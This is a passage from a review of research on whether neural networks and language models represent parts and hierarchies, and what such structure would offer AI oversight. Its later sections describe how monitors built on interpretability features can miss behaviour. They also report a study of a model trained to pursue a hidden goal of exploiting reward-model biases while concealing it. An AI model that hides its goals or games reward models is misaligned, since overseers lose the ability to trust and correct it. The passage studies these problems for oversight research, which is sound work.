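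It remains harder to establish that language models build larger phrases from smaller ones. *Derivational Probing* (2025) followed syntactic structure through the layers of BERT, and Vigneaux and colleagues cite it as evidence that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. But as with the transformers trained on artificial grammars, finding phrases with a probe doesn't show how the model computes them. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the signal for a small phrase and measures the effect on the signal for the phrase containing it, in models much larger than the ones in these studies.

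## Hierarchies among the concepts that models represent

Many papers report "concept hierarchies" in language models, but most of these hierarchies sort things by kind, so they are weak evidence about whether models represent parts. A model could represent the whole taxonomy of vehicles without representing what vehicles are made of.

### Right angles between concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. The model has a vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies each one by *h*, its final vector for the text so far, and a higher result makes the token more likely:

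probability of token *y* ∝ exp(*h* · *u*ᵧ)

By definition, adding the vector for "animal" to *h* should make every animal word more likely without changing the relative odds of any two, such as "dog" and "owl". This holds exactly only if all animal words have the same dot product with the vector.

If *a*, *b* and *m* are the vectors for animal, bird and mammal, this definition leads to two predictions:

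*a* · (*b* − *m*) = 0

*a* · (*b* − *a*) = 0

Two vectors with a dot product of zero are at right angles. The animal vector is therefore at right angles to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors, and the bird vector is the animal vector plus another vector at right angles to it. For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), bird (2, 1, 0) and mammal (2, 0, 1).

The theory covers relations between kinds, not between parts and wholes. Park and colleagues place one concept under another if every word for the first is also a word for the second. Every word for a bird is also a word for an animal, but "wheel" isn't a word for a car, so the theory predicts nothing about how models relate wheels to cars.

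The test used 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into kinds. Each concept had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. Each concept's vector was estimated from 70% of its words. The remaining words had roughly the predicted dot product with that vector, while random words had dot products close to zero. A parent concept's vector was also nearly at a right angle to the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, with a cosine close to zero. Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

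In another test, they added the direction from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06, although individual pairs of words varied by about 1.2. The change depends only on the token vectors and is the same for any text, so this test doesn't show that the model's earlier layers use the hierarchy.

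### Whether the right angles mean anything

Critics soon found similar patterns where there was no hierarchy. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the same method to made-up categories, such as one that included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "submarine", and produced similar plots. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the pattern even with random token vectors from an untrained model.

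One reason is that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Another is that Park and colleagues first whiten the token vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes them towards right angles with one another. Without whitening, the predicted right angles don't appear.

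An example adapted from *Intricacies* shows the effect of whitening. Suppose a model has six tokens, *a* to *f*, and vectors of six numbers. Whitening can then put all six exactly at right angles, each with length 1. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then:

blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = 1/3

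blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0

The prediction holds perfectly for a hierarchy that someone has just invented.

In a reply, Park pointed out that the critics' plot of "joy" and "sadness" didn't use an estimated vector for joy. When an estimated vector was used, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. In one of Park's new controls, a randomly chosen concept replaced the real parent, and the right angle disappeared. This is expected, because subtracting an unrelated parent from a child gives a difference that depends on that parent. If the parent and child vectors had equal length and were at right angles, the cosine between the parent and the difference would be −0.71. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain the right angles found with real parents.

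The bleggs raise a different problem. The parent's words include all of the child's, and this overlap alone produces right angles, as Park and colleagues confirmed by shuffling the token vectors among the words. They then broke the overlap by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words. The cosine for the shuffled vectors fell from about 0 to about −0.2, while the cosine for the real vectors stayed close to 0. This is fairly good evidence that the angles partly reflect what the words mean.

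They may still need no special mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from how often words appear near each other. After correcting for how common each word is, they found that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often. For a small taxonomy of organisms, they modelled this excess as:

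*f*(*d*) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235*d*)

Here *d* is the number of steps between two words in the taxonomy, and each extra step cuts the excess by about 71%. Nava and Wyart proved that vectors built from such statistics separate broad groups first and finer groups later. In their example, the main direction that distinguishes branches separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Vectors computed from the formula alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles, even when the overlap between word lists was broken.

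Words for wheels and cars presumably also appear together often, so a model could learn similar vectors for "wheel" and "car" from that alone, even if it doesn't represent wheels as parts of cars.

### How a dictionary can create levels

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also used to look for part features in image networks, can themselves create apparent hierarchies. Each feature an autoencoder learns has an encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder, which is the direction the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity. The training penalty on the total strength of the active features causes these apparent hierarchies.

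Larger dictionaries tend to split general features into more specific ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A researcher could compare dictionaries of different sizes and draw these features as a tree. But the model's activity is the same whichever dictionary is used, and the number of levels in the tree depends on which sizes the researcher chose.

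Chanin and colleagues consider splitting fairly harmless, because people can still identify the separate features. They found a more serious problem when they gave Gemma-2-2B words and asked for the first letter. One feature in an early layer seemed to detect words starting with S, and was active for most of them but not for "short", even though the model could spell "short" correctly. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

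The "short" feature had replaced the main feature in indicating that the word starts with S, which Chanin and colleagues call "feature absorption". Its decoder pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but the feature was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount in total. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but had little effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from its decoder.

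### Why the penalty rewards absorption

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each with length 1. The activity for "short" contains both, while the activity for "snake" contains only the first. An autoencoder could represent them in two ways:

| Word | Dictionary | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | Without absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
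| snake | With absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | Without absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| short | With absorption | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With absorption, the decoder of the "short" feature adds both directions at once. Both dictionaries rebuild the activity perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower penalty. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, Chanin and colleagues prove that the average total strength is:

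*p*(both) × (2 − δ) + *p*(general only)

If 5% of inputs contain both features and 20% contain only the general one, complete absorption lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.25. Training therefore favours absorption if the specific feature ever occurs.

An experiment with artificial data gave the same result. When four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features.

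Absorption can occur without a strict taxonomy. In another artificial test, the specific feature appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general feature's strength still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. Similarly, most pictures of cars show wheels, but wheels also appear on bicycles. An autoencoder might therefore include the wheel direction in its car feature and leave its wheel feature weak or inactive on cars. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network has no wheel signal shared between cars and bicycles.

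### Dictionaries designed to have levels

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general features intact. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the model's activity by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

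Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

Here *x* is the original activity and *x̂*ₘ is its reconstruction from the first *m* features. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one, the first group has to represent the word "short" without the "short" feature. Training therefore encourages the general feature to stay active. The design doesn't protect the general feature in this way when both features are in the same group.

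Bussmann and colleagues compared it with a standard autoencoder called BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features directly instead of penalising their strength. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
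| Variation in the activity explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka version was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. On most measures, it improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while the alternatives often got worse. Its main drawbacks were slightly less accurate reconstruction and about 50% more training time.

In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary of 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the female-word feature was no longer active for "Lily", which had its own feature. In a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features, both the general feature and the specific one were active for "Lily".

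These results show that the method avoids a known error, but not that the model itself has levels. Bussmann and colleagues chose the five sizes that produce the five levels, and the training would push general features to the front however the model was organised. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or with a different limit on active features.

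*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts matching pursuit, an older method for breaking a signal into pieces. The method picks the feature that best matches the activity, subtracts it, and then finds the best match for what remains. Suppose the activity for "bird" is (2, 1), where the first number represents being an animal and the second represents what distinguishes birds. The method first picks "animal" and subtracts (2, 0), leaving (0, 1), which it can match with a feature for what distinguishes birds.

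This fits well with Park and colleagues' geometry. They argue that separate features for "animal", "bird" and "mammal" will overlap heavily, and suggest looking instead for "animal" and the differences "bird minus animal" and "mammal minus animal". If those differences are at right angles to the parent, subtracting the parent leaves them unchanged. But the resulting dictionary would still describe kinds of things rather than their parts. Subtracting "vehicle" from "car" leaves what distinguishes cars from other vehicles, not a part such as a wheel.

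### What language models know about parts

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested models' part-whole knowledge by asking them questions about parts and by comparing the probabilities of sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car" and "The car is a part of the wheel". Models tuned to follow instructions were much better at listing an object's parts than at judging whether one thing was part of another. The two methods sometimes gave different results for the same model. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these results don't show what current models can answer.

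Wording is also ambiguous for a model that learns from text, because the same phrases express several relations. "The dog is part of the mammals" means that dogs are a kind of mammal, and "Mary has a son" uses the same verb for kinship that "the car has a wheel" uses for a part.

Proietti and Lenci also looked for the relation in the models' token vectors. A general "part of" relation might appear as a consistent direction that leads from "wheel" to "car" and from "wing" to "bird". They found no such general relation, although parts of the same class of object, such as vehicles, occupied a coherent region. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that in three other models, simple linear formulas captured grammatical relations between words, such as inflections, almost perfectly. The formulas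 did much worse on the group of dictionary relations that includes kinds and parts, especially where one word has several correct partners, as when "car" pairs with many parts or "wheel" with many wholes.

### Editing where Tokyo is

Models encode one type of part-whole relation in a form that researchers can edit. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied places, as in "Tokyo is part of Japan", and four other hierarchies, including the classification of organisms. For each level of each hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the model's activity for the child at one layer to its activity for the parent at a later layer. Running the map backwards gave a direction for "part of Japan", which they could use to read or change the country in which the model places a city. To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted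 the "part of France" direction from the activity for "Paris" at every layer and added the "part of Germany" direction.

They fitted the maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, using only facts that the models already knew. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more likely than the old one:

| Model | Places: parent read correctly (%) | Places: edit succeeded (%) | Organisms: parent read correctly (%) | Organisms: edit succeeded (%) |
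|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 | 63 | 90 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 65 | 75 | 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 55 | 81 | 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76 | 55 | 80 | 12 |

The controls were convincing. Across all five hierarchies, edits in random directions almost never worked, and shuffling the correct answers brought reading accuracy below 2%. But the standard for success was fairly loose, and in Llama 3.1 8B the new parent became the top choice among all candidates only 31% of the time. The Qwen3 14B results for organisms also show that a relation can be easy to read but hard to change.

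The results, like Proietti and Lenci's, showed little sign of a single general relation. Directions learned from one hierarchy could often be used to identify parent concepts in another, but they were much less effective for changing those concepts.

Sakata and colleagues then tested whether changing a city's country also changes its continent. When they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. When the new country was in the same region and continent, the model kept the correct region and continent 85% of the time. When the new country was on another continent, the edit changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%.

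These percentages show that the continent changed more often than the country, which shouldn't happen if the model works out the continent from the country. The direction for "part of Morocco" may instead contain a general African component that affects the continent directly. Sakata and colleagues also say they haven't shown that a change passes step by step through the hierarchy.

### Knowing about wheels and building a car from them

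Even a perfect edit of this kind would concern the information a model stores about how two things are related, whereas construction, the second of the five requirements, concerns how the network computes one signal from another. A language model could store "a wheel is part of a car" as a fact, like "Paris is the capital of France", and process the word "car" without using its signal for wheels.

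Testing whether a model stores the fact that cars have wheels requires a different experiment from testing whether it uses wheels to recognise cars. If researchers edit a multimodal model so that it places wheels on boats instead of cars, and the edit affects only stored knowledge, the model will give wrong answers about wheels but still recognise a photograph of a car. If they instead remove the wheel signal while the model processes an image of a car with only its wheels visible, a model that builds "car" from "wheel" should fail to recognise the car, even if it can still list a car's parts. InceptionV1's car neuron takes input from wheel and window detectors, but the network has no way to express that a wheel is part of a car.

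## What a known hierarchy would offer to those who oversee AI systems

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) divide the oversight of AI systems into three tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. All three are easier if people know how the model gets from its input to its answer. A part-whole hierarchy would help because people could check a large computation one piece at a time. How much it would help depends on which of the five requirements the model meets, and how closely.

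### Five possible benefits

If a model reused parts across many wholes, as an AND-OR grammar does, it could be described much more briefly, and auditors could study each part once instead of studying every combination. But if the hierarchy is only approximate, that description would be incomplete. Even a description that covers 99% of the model's behaviour could omit the behaviour an auditor is looking for, since dangerous behaviour may be rare.

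If a network were known to recognize objects from their parts, people could check its intermediate steps. A vehicle classifier could list the wheels and windows it found, and a person might notice that it had listed wheels on a boat. This check works only if the answer depends on those parts. If the model also has a shortcut, such as recognizing a car by the road underneath it, the listed parts can be correct even when the answer comes from the shortcut, and the check gives false reassurance.

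People could also predict what a model will do with new combinations of familiar parts. These predictions depend especially on how the parts are arranged, because "check the invoice, then pay it" and "pay the invoice, then check it" have the same parts in a different order. An approximate hierarchy may give good predictions for ordinary combinations but bad ones for exceptions such as "spill the beans", and people most need predictions for unusual combinations.

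Finding the source of an error often requires knowing which whole the network assigned each part to. If a driving system brakes for no apparent reason, investigators may want to know whether it failed to detect a wheel or assigned the wheel to the wrong car. When the known hierarchy is incomplete, an error can start outside it and first become visible inside it, so investigators might repair a component that was working.

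Editing one part without disturbing others requires strict part coding, in which the signal for a wheel represents nothing else. If the wheel signal also carries information about clocks, removing it could damage the model's recognition of clocks, and nobody may think to test for that damage. Sakata and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they edited a model's information about which country a city belongs to.

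Small inaccuracies also add up. If an explanation is right about each step 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it is right about all five steps of a chain only 77% of the time.

### Recognising partly hidden vehicles

The clearest evidence that explicit parts help comes from image classifiers built around parts. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) replaced the last stage of VGG-16 with a part model. They grouped the network's feature vectors into clusters, which often correspond to similar-looking pieces of objects. The model learns how likely each cluster is at each position for each type of vehicle, including where a car's tyres usually appear. It learns four versions of this layout per vehicle type to cover different viewpoints.

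A separate "occluder" model describes the features that tend to appear in images without vehicles. At each position *p*, the classifier uses whichever model explains the features better:

score = Σₚ max(*E*ₚ, *O*ₚ)

Here *E*ₚ measures how well the vehicle model explains the features, and *O*ₚ measures how well the occluder model explains them. If a tree hides the front wheel, the occluder model explains the features there, so the missing wheel lowers the score for "car" only slightly.

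Kortylewski and colleagues trained the classifiers on fully visible vehicles, except in the last row of this table. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test images | VGG-16 | With the part model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible vehicles | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| 60–80% covered by pasted objects | 62.2 | 88.4 |
| Average with artificial covering | 83.6 | 95.4 |
| Average with real obstructions | 82.4 | 93.0 |
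| Real obstructions, after training on artificially covered vehicles | 90.6 | 94.4 |

The part model helps most when much of the vehicle is hidden, and it doesn't reduce accuracy when the vehicle is fully visible. But training an ordinary network on covered vehicles closed almost two-thirds of the gap on real photographs, so such a network can learn much of this ability from suitable examples. VGG-16 also lacks both the part model and the occluder model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. TDAPNet, a rival network that uses attention to filter out features from covered regions, averaged 92.8% on the artificial images but only 86.5% on the real ones.

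The classifier can also produce a map of the regions it treats as hidden, even though its training labels name only the type of vehicle. An investigator could use this map to see whether the classifier had ignored something important. But Kortylewski and colleagues measured the maps' accuracy only for images that it classified correctly, so their figures don't show how useful the maps are for explaining mistakes.

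### Parts under adversarial attack

An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The standard defence is to include attacked images in the training data. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this defence works better in a network that has to use parts. The first stage of their model labels each pixel with an object part, and a very small classifier then names the object. The classifier receives only the map of parts, so the design guarantees that the model builds its answer from them.

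One of their training methods lets researchers choose the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack. They set it so that the part model and a standard ResNet-50 were both about 91% accurate on unaltered images of animals and other objects. Under attack, the part model was right 24.1% of the time and ResNet-50 was right 7.7% of the time. The part model also did better on two other datasets, by about 10 and 17 percentage points.

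With another training method, they compared versions of the part model trained with and without part labels:

| Model | Part labels used? | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Part model | No | 78.1 | 39.9 |
| Part model | Yes | 86.5 | 39.2 |

The labels greatly improved ordinary accuracy but not accuracy under attack. Because the two trade off, a model with higher ordinary accuracy may be able to give up some of it for higher accuracy under attack. This comparison doesn't establish how much of the 24.1% in the first experiment came from the labels.

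The successful attacks show that an intermediate step is a poor check on an answer if the same disturbance can corrupt both. These attacks usually left the outlines of the parts intact but changed which kind of object the parts seemed to belong to, so a person who checked the part map would find parts that agreed with the wrong answer.

Sitawarin and colleagues classified only 11 broad categories in their main dataset, partly because part labels are expensive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, labelled parts in 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which took 50 annotators about 8,000 hours. They used another network to estimate part labels for the remaining training images. Adding part labels to adversarial training improved resistance to attack across all 1,000 categories. *Feature Averaging* (2024) also found, in theory and in experiments, that more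 detailed labels make classifiers more robust.

The newer model uses the part labels as extra guidance during training and needs no additional computation afterwards. Learning about parts can apparently make a network more robust even if it doesn't base its answer on a part map that people can inspect. Part labels can therefore improve performance without making oversight easier.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

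A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in two stages and can use any list of labelled concepts. The first stage might predict whether a vehicle has wheels, windows and a cargo bed, and the second would identify the type of vehicle from those predictions alone. If the model wrongly predicts a cargo bed, a person can correct that prediction and see whether the answer changes.

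The concepts may carry more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. The first stage usually produces probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose it gives "has wheels" a probability of 0.97 for every car and 0.93 for every lorry. Both values mean the vehicle has wheels, but the second stage can use the difference to tell cars from lorries.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the answer as:

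*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Here *C* is the true concept label, *Ĉ* is the model's version of it, and *Y* is the correct category. *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With equal numbers of cars and lorries, the true label "has wheels" doesn't distinguish them, so *I*(*C*; *Y*) is 0 bits. The model's probability for that label identifies the vehicle completely, so *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) is 1 bit.

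Leakage can be so severe that uninformative concepts still lead to accurate answers, as in a case described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that restricting concepts to yes or no weakens leakage but doesn't eliminate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is also hard to notice because it doesn't directly harm the model's performance.

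Oversight suffers because people can misread the concepts and can't correct them reliably. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists both problems. In the vehicle example, a person who raised a lorry's wheel probability from 0.93 to 1, meaning to correct it, could make the model classify the lorry as a car.

Researchers can test for leakage by shuffling the concepts. If the answers depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten categories. They can also replace the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones, which should not make the answers worse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) introduces a design that showed no sign of leakage in these tests, while an existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. Leakage is therefore avoidable in some models, but an overseer has to test for it.

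Sparse autoencoders can also mislead a monitor through feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A monitor that relied on one general feature for financial fraud could miss a common type of fraud that had its own feature. An auditor who assumed a hierarchy in which every specific case also activates the general feature would have no reason to look for the cases the monitor missed. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce this risk, and a probe that reads the model's activity directly doesn't depend on the autoencoder's features.

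### Tracing the steps in a language model

Researchers use attribution graphs to try to recover intermediate steps from a model that wasn't designed to make them readable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which replaces some of the model's components with an approximate copy built from features that are easier to interpret. Researchers can then draw a graph for a single prompt that shows which features influenced one another and the answer.

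One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California features, and its output changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. In this case, researchers could check one intermediate step and change it without much effect on another.

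The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin. A monitor could correctly detect that the model took the Texas step, but the answer might have come partly or mainly from the direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths of this kind for almost every prompt they investigated.

A bigger limitation is that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues think the approach could lead to safety audits, but they warn that the 2025 version is very likely to miss important computation.

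### Training a model to have simple circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose computations are simpler from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Because each neuron has few connections, the model is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

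The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the type forward to the end of the text. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

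Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. This circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. If the average is high, which indicates a list inside another list, the model closes with two brackets instead of one. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and there are two opening brackets. Among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, and the model correctly closes both lists. Among 50 tokens, the average is only 0.04, so the model should wrongly close just one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that people who know a model's mechanism can use it to predict failures they have not yet seen.

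Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a researcher spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

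Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a leading model this way. They suggest training a sparse model to match an ordinary one on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusals. In an early test, they edited a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the edit to an ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. They accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

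A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. This strengthens the case that sparse models are easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

### Harmful intent may not have parts

A car has wheels and windows whether or not a network represents them, but harmful intent need not have parts in this sense. If a model built "deception" from signals for a false statement, a trusting user and a hidden benefit, an overseer could watch for the model combining them. But the model could instead have a single signal for the whole intention, or a general tendency that affects many answers without any such signal.

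Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned not to reveal this goal. One of its features, which represented the biases, was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Training had apparently attached the goal to the model's role as an assistant, so the model didn't need to assemble it from clues in each conversation.

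The goal still affected what the model wrote. The model had a habit of following a requested poem with an extra rhyme about having written it. In one example, suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the probability of that extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the main feature was active would raise one in every conversation. The model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes, even for soup, came mostly from pathways that didn't depend on the bias features. This was one artificially trained model, so hidden goals may take other forms in other models.

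### Whether to explain models piece by piece

Supporters of explaining models piece by piece argue that it can reveal steps that don't appear in a model's answers, and that knowing the mechanism lets people predict behaviour in untested situations. The hidden goal is an example of the first, and the long lists are an example of the second. Internal evidence also matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because they may behave differently in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

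Critics think the effort would be better spent on simpler methods. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the project a "misguided quest" in the title of a 2025 essay. Simpler methods may be enough because many oversight decisions don't require a full explanation. To block a harmful action, a monitor has to detect that something is wrong, but it doesn't need an account of how the model got there. A probe needs only labelled examples and a little computation, and it can work whether or not the model has a hierarchy. In the study of bird photographs by Klotz and colleagues, for example, a simple probe did much better than autoencoder features.

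Behavioural methods also work on models that nobody can yet explain. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and others now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, written reasoning or both. These reviews cover what the system does, whereas a circuit usually explains one narrow behaviour.

Simple methods also have weaknesses. A probe may miss kinds of harm that its training examples didn't include, and it may read information that the model doesn't use. Behavioural tests can't cover every situation. Detailed explanations can help with these problems, for example by showing whether changing the signal that a probe reads also changes the model's decision. But the explanations need the same kind of testing, since several hierarchies can fit one network.

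For routine monitoring, the case for probes and behavioural checks is currently stronger than the case for piecewise explanations. Attribution graphs explained too few prompts, and sparse models require too much compute to replace the models people use. Piecewise explanations are more useful when an investigator has a specific question about one incident, such as which step produced a wrong answer, and can spend a day or more on a single circuit.
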